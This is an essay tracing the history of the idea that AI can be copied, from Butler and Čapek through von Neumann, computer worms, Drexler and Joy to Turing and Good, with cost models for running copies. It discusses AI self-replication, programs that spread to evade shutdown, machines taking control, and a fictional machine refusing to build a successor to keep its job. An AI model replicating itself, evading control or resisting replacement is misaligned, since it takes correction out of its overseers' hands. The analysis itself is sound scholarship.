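# AI as intelligence that can be copied: the history of an idea in writing on AI risk

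## What it means to say that AI can be copied

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program together with the data it uses, and anyone who holds a program can duplicate it at almost no cost. Many writers on AI risk also assume that once one capable machine exists, many more will quickly follow. That conclusion also depends on what computers cost, because every working copy has to run on one. The idea that AI can be copied has forerunners in nineteenth-century speculation about machines that reproduce. Later writers have pictured the machine very differently, some as a single vast installation and others as a program that would run on hardware many people could buy.

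Copying matters to AI risk because it can make a system more powerful. A system that is no match for a government on its own might become one if it were running in a hundred thousand places. A file can also cross the world in hours, much faster than anyone can build a factory or train a workforce. Once strangers have copies, nobody can be sure of recovering them all.

An intelligence explosion, a term coined by the British statistician I. J. Good, is a process in which machines design better machines, which in turn design better ones. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long they expect it to last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thought it might take days rather than years. Neither requires copying, since a single machine that kept rewriting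 its own program would satisfy both definitions. Copies matter to the argument because they add labour. If one machine can do the work of an AI researcher, a thousand copies might do the work of a thousand researchers, provided that the work can be divided and nothing else is in short supply. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that experiments, chip production and access to data may still delay the whole cycle, however fast any one task goes.

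### Stored copies and running copies

A processor's instruction set is the fixed list of elementary operations it can carry out, such as adding two numbers, fetching a number from memory or jumping to another point in the program. Two processors with different circuits can share an instruction set, and a program prepared for one will then run on the other. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) describes the instruction set as the boundary between software and hardware. Everything on the software side is a string of digits, which a computer can copy exactly. The "mortal" computation of the title, by contrast, can run only on the hardware it arose on. A surgeon's skill is like that, at least for now, because nobody knows how to read it out of one brain and load it into another.

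Most present-day AI systems are neural networks. Developers train these systems rather than programming their abilities line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the network performs well. Copying such a system means copying the file of weights and a comparatively short program for using them. The training, which is the expensive part, does not have to be repeated.

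A duplicate of the file is a stored copy, whereas a running copy is one at work on its own hardware or on a share of a larger machine. Running a copy can take far more hardware than storing one. *Kimi K3*, a language model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has released for anyone to download, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The chip maker AMD puts the file at about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To run a single copy, AMD's engineers spread that file across eight of the company's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI).

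*From Hype to ROI* (2026), a study of what language models cost the organisations that adopt them, uses the word "replica" for one copy of a model loaded in memory and ready to serve requests. To find how many GPUs a replica needs, it multiplies the number of parameters by two bytes, divides by the memory of one GPU and rounds up. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes by this rule, so it needs two GPUs of 80 gigabytes each. The study then multiplies by the number of replicas that the workload requires, so the hardware bill rises in steps as use grows. But two bytes per parameter is an engineering choice. Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes at that rate, while its released file uses a little over half a byte per parameter. A running copy can therefore need far fewer chips of the same kind when its parameters are stored in fewer bytes.

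Counting running copies is harder than counting files, because one loaded copy usually serves many people at once. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, shows why it pays to handle requests in batches. One reading of the weights serves the whole batch, while the arithmetic grows with every request added. Until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, an additional request costs no additional time. In Erdil's simplest case, with short conversations on a single chip, the two are equal at a batch of

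b* = p × C / (2 × B)

where p is the number of bytes per parameter, C the chip's operations per second and B the bytes it can read per second. For a chip that performs 10^15 operations and reads 3 × 10^12 bytes a second, with two bytes per parameter, b* is about 330. That chip holds one copy of the model and carries on some 330 conversations.

Whether this amounts to one running copy or 330 depends on what the count is for. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entity would have a mind if a language model involved one. They distinguish the model (the abstract function that the weights define) from the physical instance (a piece of hardware running it) and the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation). Physical and virtual instances do not correspond one to one, because a GPU may host many conversations and successive steps of one conversation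 may run on servers in different states. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) faces the same problem in counting systems that can be transmitted, cloned or forked, and considers counting elementary computations instead. That avoids the question of identity, but it is unclear what the resulting number means. A claim that "a million copies" could run is therefore hard to interpret unless its author specifies what counts as a copy.

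### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that AI can be copied may mean that a system's owner can duplicate it, that what one machine learns can pass to another, that the system can duplicate itself, or that the copies can act together. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

Duplication by the owner is the best established kind of copying. It is routine for any program, and every download of an open model is an example. The duplicate is exact only at the moment of copying. *The Universe of Minds* (2014) argues that minds cannot be cloned at all, because two copies immediately begin to have different experiences and soon differ as identical twins do. This may be right about identity, but it does little to weaken arguments about risk or economics, which require only that the duplicate start with all the abilities of the original.

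AI developers can transfer some of what one model has learned to another without copying the model. In a method called distillation, they train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which is faster than the teaching people use to pass on what they know. Raj describes a recent case in *Muse Glimmer*. Meta trained Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop, partly on outputs from its much larger Muse Spark. Glimmer acquired some of Spark's abilities this way without being a copy of it.

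Copying a system also does not guarantee that the copies will share what they learn afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki note that what a user tells a language model during a conversation does not change its weights, although the surrounding software may keep a record of it. One copy can therefore solve a problem while thousands of others lack the solution, until somebody retrains the model or gives them the record.

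Copying a model's weights also copies what it has already learned, so a thief who takes the file gets that learning too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) imagines a model trained on a large body of classified documents that officials had kept in separate compartments, and suggests that copying the model would be similar to stealing all of the documents. The comparison is somewhat too strong, since a model does not retain all its training text in retrievable form, but a thief could still get information from many compartments by stealing a single file.

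In self-replication, the program does the copying, so it also needs access to its own weights, another computer with enough memory, and permission or some other means to start itself there. Intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient. Computer viruses replicate without any, and a very capable model that cannot access its own file cannot copy it, even if its owner could do so easily. Why a system would copy itself is a separate question. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts about AI systems that might have experiences of their own, lists "ease of replication" and an "internal drive to replicate" as separate reasons why the number of such systems could grow quickly. People's demand for more workers would be reason enough to copy the systems, even if the systems had no such drive.

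Coordination among copies is the claim least supported by the mere fact that AI can be copied. Sienicki and Sienicki call the number of copies an inadequate measure of effective capability, because useful work also depends on local information, tools and permissions, and parallel copies may coordinate unreliably. The copies' outputs may also not be independent. If a model tends to make a certain mistake, a thousand copies asked for a second opinion may all repeat it, and an attacker who finds a weakness in one copy has probably found it in all of them. However, copies that share their weights might predict one another more easily than unrelated systems would. Finding out which of these effects is stronger requires observing systems at work.

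### What the copies cost

A small model of costs shows when many machines follow the first. Let F be the first-copy cost, meaning everything spent to create the first working system, including research and training. Let h be the cost of the hardware that one running copy needs, with its energy, and let H be the total budget for such hardware. The number of running copies is then

N = H / h

and the average cost of each, once the first-copy cost is shared out among them, is

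F / N + h.

Suppose an AI system costs $1 billion to create, each running copy needs $50,000 of hardware, and the owner has another $1 billion to spend on hardware. The owner can then run 20,000 copies at an average cost of $100,000 each, half for hardware and half for a share of the cost of creating the system. If each running copy instead needed a $1 billion machine, the same budget would run only one copy, at a cost of $2 billion, although the owner could still store as many copies as he liked.

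F does not appear in the formula for N. An enormous first-copy cost may prevent anyone from building the first system, but once it exists, the number of copies depends only on the hardware budget and the hardware each copy needs. The average cost can be rewritten as h × (1 + F/H), so a larger hardware budget spreads the first-copy cost over more copies, but the average never falls below h. In the essay where he imagined a takeoff of days, Bostrom wrote that a further copy of an artificial mind would cost next to nothing, "hardware aside". That hardware costs $50,000 per copy in the first invented case and $1 billion in the other.

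Today's systems look much more like the case in which copies are cheap to run. According to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026), Meta's Muse Spark Open, an 800-billion-parameter model that anyone may download, can run on four desktop computers costing roughly $38,000 together. The research organisation Epoch AI says that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running instance needs only a few dozen.

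That ratio also matters for the budget, because the chips that trained a model can later run it, so part of H has already been paid for under F. *Futures with Digital Minds* lists this reuse of training computers among the reasons to expect rapid growth. Such reuse is one route to a hardware overhang, in which far more computing power exists than the first capable program needs, so many copies can start at once.

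The two costs are also linked, since a developer can often spend more on training to make each copy cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that using ten times as much computation in training cuts the computation needed to run the model for the same output roughly tenfold, and that this trade-off holds over a few orders of magnitude at most. If the owner in the cheap case could apply it to all of F, paying $10 billion to bring h down to $5,000, the $1 billion hardware budget would run 200,000 copies at an average cost of $55,000 each.

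Even when each copy is cheap, running many of them can cost a lot. Erdil observes that the combined cost of running language models now matches, and in some cases exceeds, the cost of training them. The formula also treats H as fixed, but an owner whose copies earn more than they cost can buy hardware to run more, up to the limits of chip supply and electricity.

The history of the idea depends on whether writers imagined AI as expensive or cheap to copy. In the 1960s, Good wrote of a first machine that would be very expensive. Two decades later, Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, stated that duplicates would be cheap. A reader used to downloadable models can easily assume that older texts also had cheap copies in mind, and so read into them a prediction of many AIs that the writer never made.

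## Machines that reproduce themselves: from Butler to Joy, 1863–2000

In the oldest form of the idea, which predates the computer, machines multiply as animals do. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied Charles Darwin's theory of evolution, published less than four years earlier, to machines. Butler traced all machines back to the lever and suggested that their usefulness to people had shaped their development as natural selection shapes that of plants and animals. He concluded that people were creating their own successors and would "in the course of ages" become the inferior race.

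Butler was not consistent about reproduction. He first wrote that machines would always need people for "the parturition of their young", and he took comfort from this because it would give machines a reason to treat people kindly, even as their masters. A little further on he allowed that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs, because people had every interest in helping them do so. He noted that machinery already helped make machinery, although two steam engines still seemed a long way from producing offspring together. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were already enslaved.

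Butler returned to the question in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country whose people fought a civil war over machinery and then destroyed most of it. The chapter *The Book of the Machines* gives the first part of the treatise that started the conflict. Its fictional author sees one reason to doubt that conscious machines could descend from existing ones. Machines seem to have no reproductive system, but he promises to show that this lack is "only apparent".

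In the following chapter he answers that nearly every machine is the product of other machines. He considers the objection that people have to set those machines to work, and replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people may be part of the machines' system in the same way. Another objection is that no steam engine has ever made another. He replies that an engine is less like one animal than like a city, because specialised machines breed each of its parts and a separate branch of the system puts them together.

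This describes industry very well, but it answers the objection only by changing what reproduces, from a machine to a whole economy of foundries, machine tools and workers. No single machine in that economy could found a population. The treatise's writer also doesn't worry much about how many machines there are. He fears the "extraordinary rapidity" with which they are turning into something different, and he compares their progress over a thousand years with the twenty million years that conscious life may have taken. Neither the letter nor the novel claims that one dangerous machine would soon be followed by many.

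It is also uncertain how literally Butler meant any of this. Some reviewers thought the machine chapters were an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd, and Butler rejected that reading in his preface to *Erewhon*. His denial makes his view of Darwin clear, but it does not show that he meant the satire as a forecast. Later readers have often treated it as one, including the mathematician Alan Turing, who mentioned *Erewhon* when he spoke of machines taking control.

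### A factory and a lost formula

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play that opened in January 1921, gave English the word "robot". Its Robots are artificial workers, mass-produced in a factory from a substance that behaves like living tissue. In the English version of 1923, the inventor, old Rossum, spends ten years on his first artificial man, which lives for three days. A younger Rossum, an engineer, then simplifies the design by leaving out everything a worker does not need. When the play begins, the factory mixes the ingredients for a thousand Robots at a time and has 347,000 Robots in its warehouse.

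In Čapek's play, a Robot cost $10,000 fifteen years before the action begins and now costs $150, clothes included. It works for three-quarters of a cent an hour, "food and all", and does the work of two and a half people. A Robot that worked day and night would cost about $66 a year to run, so its upkeep would exceed its purchase price in less than two and a half years. In this world the first copy is expensive and further copies are cheap, but each copy still needs a body, which takes materials and a place on the production line.

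The head of the factory's physiological department secretly alters the formula to make a few hundred Robots more human, and these lead a revolt. Governments have long been buying Robots as soldiers, and the revolt succeeds because Robots now far outnumber people. The Robots kill everyone except Alquist, the company's builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. They then find that they cannot replace themselves, because the only manuscript of the formula has been burned. *RUR*, an online guide to the play, quotes a Robot's complaint that the machines now turn out "nothing but bloody chunks of meat".

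The Robots own the factory and have all the labour they could want, but they lack the description of a Robot, which no Robot carries inside it. By contrast, any computer that runs a trained neural network holds the network's weights in its memory. Whoever controls a running copy can therefore usually make a stored copy, and destroying the developer's file would not prevent further copying.

### Von Neumann's automaton

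In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would have to contain to make more of its own kind. He began with the puzzle of why organisms don't degenerate, as a line of self-reproducing machines apparently should. Organisms produce others as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their complexity has even grown. But if one automaton (a machine that follows fixed rules) builds another, it must hold a complete description of the thing it builds and the equipment to carry out that description, so the parent ought to be more complicated than its offspring.

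Von Neumann's *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* sets the problem in a reservoir where elementary parts float about in large numbers. About a dozen kinds of part are enough. Can someone assemble from these parts a machine that will go on to assemble others exactly like itself? Von Neumann built up his answer from separate devices:

- A constructor, A. Given a description I of any automaton, it gathers parts from the reservoir and builds that automaton.
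- A copier, B. Given any description I, it makes a second one. Von Neumann compared it to a machine that reads a punched tape and punches an identical tape.
- A controller, C. It first has A build the automaton that I describes. It then has B copy I, inserts the copy into the new automaton and releases the result into the reservoir.

Call the three together D, so that D = A + B + C. D cannot reproduce yet, because it has no description to work from. The designer now writes a description of D, called I_D, and inserts it into D. The result is

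E = D + I_D.

When E runs, A reads I_D and builds a new D. B then copies I_D, and C puts the copy into the new D. C then releases the combined D + I_D, which is a second E.

The order of these steps avoids an infinite regress. I_D describes only D, because a description of the whole of E would have to include a description of itself, which would include another, and so on. The copier gives the offspring its own I_D by duplicating the description without interpreting it. One tape thus serves first as instructions and then as data. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, treats this dual use as the fundamental feature of the design. Von Neumann compared I to a gene five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA, which living cells both read and copy.

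The scheme also allows for useful work and for evolution. If the designer replaces I_D with a description of both D and another machine F, each automaton will produce an F as well as a copy of itself. A random change to the part of the description that covers D will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but a change to the part that covers F does not prevent reproduction, so every later generation inherits it.

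Von Neumann drew a general claim about complexity from this construction. He said in 1948 that automata below a certain level of complexity can produce only automata less complicated than themselves, while those above it can reproduce themselves or even construct "higher entities". In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he went further and said that above the critical size the process can become "explosive" if properly arranged, with each automaton producing others that are more complex and have greater potential than itself. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts, but he had no good estimate and said that nobody yet knew how to measure complication. His construction shows that a machine can build another as complex as itself, but the sharp threshold and the explosion above it were conjectures.

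Von Neumann used the word "explosive" to describe growth in complexity, though it can be misread as growth in numbers. His description could fit a line of automata with only one descendant in each generation. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university notes, likewise interprets his goal as achieving the conditions for evolution, since there are simpler ways to achieve replication alone. His idea is therefore closer to Good's intelligence explosion than to a swarm of identical machines.

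He did discuss numbers in the same lectures, when he was talking about the origin of life. He said that living organisms are so improbable that their existence seems a miracle, but that once an accident has produced one, "there will be many of them, at least if the milieu is reasonable". This is an early and clear statement that the first one leads to many, provided the milieu is suitable. The reservoir easily meets that condition because it supplies finished parts without limit.

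Von Neumann conceded that by taking the parts for granted he had thrown out half of the problem, possibly the more important half. *From Idea to Reality* adds that he did not deal with fuel or energy, or give the machine a way to repair itself. He later designed a version that lives on a grid of squares, each changing state according to its neighbours. One machine with its tape would have filled about 200,000 squares, and no computer of his time could run it. In 1995, Pesavento described a somewhat simplified working version in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

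### Programs that spread

Most of the neglected half of the problem disappears inside a computer, where the parts are memory cells, the electricity is already supplied, and building an offspring means writing numbers into memory. Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian scientist, made the first such experiments in 1953, on the computer that von Neumann's group had built in Princeton. *From Idea to Reality* describes his world as a strip of squares, each empty or holding an integer. In the simplest version, which he worked out by hand on graph paper, a number n copies itself into the square n places away, to one side if it is positive and to the other if it is negative. If two numbers would land in the same square, a different number appears there, which counts as a mutation. For the computer he changed the rule so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby.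 Both parasites and groups of numbers that sustained one another then emerged.

The rule that governs Barricelli's strip copies the numbers, which contain no constructor or copier of their own. He therefore assumed at the start the copying mechanism that von Neumann had set out to build. Computer viruses and worms likewise use the file-copying instructions already on the machine they run on. This is why self-replication in software took a few lines of code, while von Neumann's automaton took decades to implement.

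Novelists imagined what this might mean on a network before most computer users had used one. In John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a fugitive programmer releases a "tapeworm" into the data network of a heavily surveilled United States, and it exposes the government's secrets. The authorities cannot kill it, because if they disable one segment, a duplicate survives at another station and the worm restores what it has lost. Shutting down the network would get rid of the worm, but the country can no longer do without the network.

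In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program that spreads itself between computers also becomes intelligent. A student at the University of Waterloo writes it to break into IBM mainframes over telephone lines, and gives it drives to acquire more memory and avoid detection. He thinks he has lost it, but it keeps spreading through thousands of computers, becomes conscious and contacts him.

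In both books, the copies all belong to a single character. Brunner's worm uses its duplicates as spare parts, and Ryan's P-1 is one mind that grows as it takes over more machines. Neither author describes a population of separate minds or a workforce in which each copy does a different job, so anyone who cites these novels as forecasts of many AIs is adding an idea that isn't in them.

John Shoch and Jon Hupp, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, took the word "worm" from Brunner for programs that spread across idle computers in their building, and they published an account in 1982. These worms did useful work, and when a machine dropped out, the remaining segments looked for another. One night they left a small worm running and it went wrong. In the morning they found crashed computers all over the building, and when somebody restarted one, the worm came back and crashed it again. They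 used a built-in command to stop every segment at once. The researchers owned all the machines, so they could recover every copy.

### Assemblers, grey goo and Joy's warning

While these programs moved into ready-made machines, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler took the idea back to matter. *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build objects by putting reactive molecules in place one after another. An assembler with the right instructions could build another assembler. Drexler imagined one that needed a thousand seconds to do so, in a bottle of suitable chemicals. With a doubling time T, the number after a time t is

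N(t) = 2^(t/T),

and ten hours is 36 doublings, which gives about 68 billion. In less than two days, by Drexler's reckoning, the assemblers would outweigh the Earth. He added that the bottle would have run dry long before then.

Drexler worried about replicators that could survive in nature. Artificial bacteria able to feed on almost anything might outcompete real bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the grey goo problem. Drexler contrasted such replicators with nuclear weapons. A country would need large amounts of exotic hardware and rare isotopes to devastate the Earth with bombs, but a single speck made of common elements would be enough if it could replicate, because no one would have to build the other copies.

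Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the argument to a wide public in April 2000 with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* magazine. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century because their products could replicate themselves. A bomb explodes once, while one robot, engineered organism or nanomachine could become many and get out of control. He also thought these technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause a catastrophe. He proposed giving up research in the most dangerous areas.

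Of Joy's three technologies, only engineered organisms could already replicate, because organisms do so naturally and engineers only change their traits. Neither Drexler's nanomachines nor intelligent robots existed, but Joy thought that computers might be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030, and that it would then be a small step to a robot species that made improved copies of itself. The step may well be small for the robot's program, but copying its body would also require motors, batteries and processors, and something like Butler's city of specialised machines to make them.

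### What a physical replicator needs

The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas worked out some of the physical limits in 2000. Replicators that turned living matter into copies of themselves would have to break and remake chemical bonds, which he took to require about 100 megajoules per kilogram. That energy would end up as heat. He calculated that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by no more than about 4 °C would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect. Grey goo is still possible on these figures, but people could have many months to respond to the slower replicators, rather than days.

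Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, doubted that assemblers could exist. In a 2001 article he argued that an assembler's fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too thick to work in so small a space, and that the atoms they handled would stick to them. Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines of living cells, build complicated molecules without fingers. This is a fair defence of molecular machinery in general, but a weaker one of a machine that could build almost anything, because ribosomes make only proteins. Smalley also showed why replication had seemed necessary. A lone assembler placing a billion atoms a second would take about 19 million years to make an ounce or so of material. Useful quantities would require enormous numbers of assemblers, and the obvious way to get them was to have assemblers make more.

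Chris Phoenix and Drexler disputed that last inference in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004). They described "nanofactories", in which large numbers of tiny fabricating devices stay fixed in place, work under outside control and join small components into larger ones. A nanofactory could make the parts of another, so productive capacity could still grow exponentially. But the devices inside it could not move about, live on natural resources or evolve by small mutations. Useful nanotechnology would therefore not need free-living replicators. Somebody could still build one, though it would be very difficult and bring little benefit, and Phoenix and Drexler wanted this prohibited. They were more worried about the weapons that nanofactories might produce.

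They distinguish rapid multiplication from self-replication. The owner of a nanofactory decides whether to build a second, much as the directors of Čapek's company decide how many Robots to make. Exponential growth is still possible, and still dangerous if the owner is reckless or at war, but a speck can no longer escape and multiply on its own.

### Where the analogy with software fails

Joy had spent much of his career on computer networks and knew that programs could replicate out of control. He considered this a nuisance that at worst disabled a machine or took down a network, and he reserved his alarm for replicators that could damage the physical world. His judgement was right for the worms of his day, which could do little besides spread, but it does not apply to a program that can do skilled work wherever it spreads.

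Physical replicators and self-copying programs both multiply by doubling, and both are hard to contain because one surviving copy can restore the whole population. But a physical replicator makes its own hardware out of whatever it finds, so its numbers are limited by materials, energy and heat rather than by a budget. A program copies only its code and has to find a computer that somebody else has built.

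Suppose that a program takes an hour to copy itself to a new computer and start there, and that every copy does the same. After twenty hours there are about a million copies. If the program can reach only a million computers large enough to run it, growth then stops, and the copies cannot double again until factories have made another million computers. A physical replicator would build the new machines itself, but the program does not have to build the first million. A large stock of existing computers therefore matters much more to software than to Drexler's assemblers.

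Biological language also suggests that copies vary, which copies of software usually do not. Butler's machines and von Neumann's automata evolve because offspring can differ from their parents. Exact copies of a program do not evolve unless a programmer, further training or the program itself changes them.

The largest difference is that bacteria divide on their own, while useful software spreads mostly because people copy it. Butler's bees are therefore a better analogy for the software industry than Drexler's speck. People could still copy a program even if the objections to physical replicators were right and the program failed a modern test of self-replication.

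## One great machine: Turing and Good, 1950–1970

A program can move from one computer to another only because computers are general-purpose machines. Alan Turing explained why in 1950, when few electronic computers existed. His explanation provides the basis for a theory of easily copied machine intelligence, but neither he nor I. J. Good, who wrote the other founding texts on machines that surpass people, developed one.

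In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing began with machines that jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless somebody stops it with a lever, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. A small table describes the wheel completely by giving the next position for each present position and lever setting. A person or a digital computer can use the table to work out what the wheel will do. If the computer is fast enough and has enough storage, nobody who sees only the outputs can tell it from the original. Given a different table, the same computer will imitate a different machine. Turing called such computers universal and concluded that, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new task.

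This makes copying possible in principle. If a thinking machine is of this kind, some table describes everything it would do, and any computer with enough speed and storage can work from that table. Turing, however, used universality to replace the vague question of whether machines can think with one about a single digital computer. He asked whether that computer, with enough storage and a suitable program, could answer typed questions so well that people took it for a person.

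Turing guessed that the machine would need a store of about a billion binary digits, half the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. That was some 6,000 times the storage of the computer he used at Manchester, which held about 165,000 digits. He expected engineers to manage this and thought the problem was "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job, if they threw nothing away. A second computer of the same type could then run the finished program without anyone repeating those 3,000 years of skilled work. Turing did not mention this saving, but looked for a way to produce the first program with less work.

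Turing's solution was to write a program resembling a child's mind and then educate it. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another design. Turing assumed that educating a machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. If each machine had to be taught separately, the number of educated machines could grow only as fast as teachers could train them. Copying an educated machine's memory would also copy its education, but Turing did not discuss doing this.

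### The radio lecture of 1951

Turing came closer to the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He imagined a schoolmaster who would teach the machine without knowing how it worked, and a mechanic who would maintain it but take no part in the teaching. If the mechanic suspected a fault, he could return the machine to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there. This would require a stored copy of the earlier state. The mechanic could presumably have loaded that copy into a second machine of the same design, but Turing had him use it only to correct the education of the first.

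The lecture also contains a remark about chance, in which Turing considers many machines, each with its own history. He wanted each machine to have a random element, a tape of noughts and ones that would settle some of its choices. An experimenter could steer a machine's development by faking its tape at ten places. Ten choices between two options can turn out in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, so about one machine in 1,024 would make the same ten choices by luck and develop as well as the one with the faked tape. Turing warned that the figure could not be exact, because "degree of development" is subjective. Once one machine had turned out well, copying it would be a much easier way to get a second than raising another thousand, but Turing's remark does not mention copying.

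Turing predicted that machines would take control. He thought they would soon outstrip people because they would not die and could converse with one another to sharpen their wits. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes the prediction in a timeline of early arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk, but omits the sentence that gives these reasons. Neither reason is that machines can be copied. A machine that does not die keeps its expensive education, and conversation allows it to pass on what it has learned. Both advantages would apply equally to a dozen machines or a million. Turing referred to machines in the plural but did not say how many there would be or how people would come to have more than one.

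### Good's first explosion

Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. He gave an early version of his best-known argument in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, mainly about perceptrons, an early type of neural network. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) supposed that somebody had designed a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000". People could then have it design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and people would no longer need to work.

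It is unclear from Good's wording whether the $100 million is the one-time cost of the design or the price of each finished machine. He had no need to distinguish them, because in his argument one machine was enough to start the intelligence explosion.

The lecture nevertheless ends with Good's clearest statement about how many machines there would be. He thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it was near a critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having "a great many exceedingly good ones". This is very close to the later assumption that many machines will quickly follow the first, and it counts against any claim that Good only ever imagined one. But he gave the critical size as his reason, and he did not say that anyone would copy a finished machine. The many machines might equally be new designs, built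 after machines had taken over engineering. Good valued research on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

Earlier in the lecture, Good considered machines that start out identical. He believed that the fine wiring of the brain is largely random at birth, and saw advantages in wiring an artificial brain at random too. If the designer used pseudo-random numbers, which look random but come from a fixed rule, all the automata produced would have "identical initial states". He compared this with the way such numbers make calculations easier to check. Each automaton would still have to learn everything for itself.

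### One oracle under the United Nations

In 1962 Good contributed a short essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, to *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology he edited. He again expected to train the machine like a baby, by demonstration, reward and punishment, and later by talking to it. He thought the main difficulty would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much, but a further "small percentage increase" would be enough to reach the level of the baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine".

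In a note to the essay, Good considered whether a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organise and would become mentally unbalanced, as companies and countries can grow too large to run. That might explain why genius seems close to madness and why people are not much cleverer than they are. Good preferred other explanations. Geniuses are often badly treated when young, for example, and the human head may already be about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy, a limit that would not apply to an artificial brain.

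In the essay, Good expected the main machines to design low-grade robots whose "brains" would probably remain in the main machines and communicate continually with their bodies. He also thought it would be economical for the main machines to exchange information so that they could act as one, which human committees do badly because speech is slow. If the machines communicated closely enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one or several. Counting the running copies of a language model today raises a similar difficulty, although Good's case involved joining separate machines rather than dividing the work of one.

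Good also thought that there should eventually be a single oracle, controlled by the United Nations, because otherwise the machines might come into conflict. He suggested that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines could hold a summit conference by satellite and would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government.

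Despite its joke, the passage matters for how to read Good. If he had believed that cost alone would limit the world to one machine, he would have had no reason to propose that the United Nations control it. He expected at least two governments to be able to afford one. The single machine of 1962 is therefore partly a political proposal and partly a prediction about engineering.

Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He gave the cost as a power of ten in dollars, but the digitised text of the essay garbles the exponent, so it is not a reliable source for the figure. His estimate was high because he was estimating the cost of parts, and the human cerebral cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches through which it receives signals. He added that the figure might be too high, because electronic components would eventually work about a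 million times as fast as neurons.

### A hundred billion dollars' worth of neurons

The argument took its lasting form in 1965, when Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. People would never need to make another invention, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

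Every step of this works with one machine at a time, and the earlier machines could be scrapped. Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that the machine could gradually improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". He had made almost the same point in 1962, when he suggested that a selfish machine that would not produce a successor could be allowed to become larger.

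Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He based the unit on an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and a megakeynes was a million times that sum. He was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, since it might also make the human race redundant.

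Good suggested that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars each. This would pay for ten billion artificial neurons, his 1959 figure for the whole brain. At the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound, the machine would be worth nearly three million times its cost. Even so, Good doubted that anyone would provide more than about a "millikeynes" (£100 million, or $280 million), and thought that even this might be hard to raise without building the machine first. That sum would buy 28 million neurons at ten dollars each, about 0.3 per cent of a brain.

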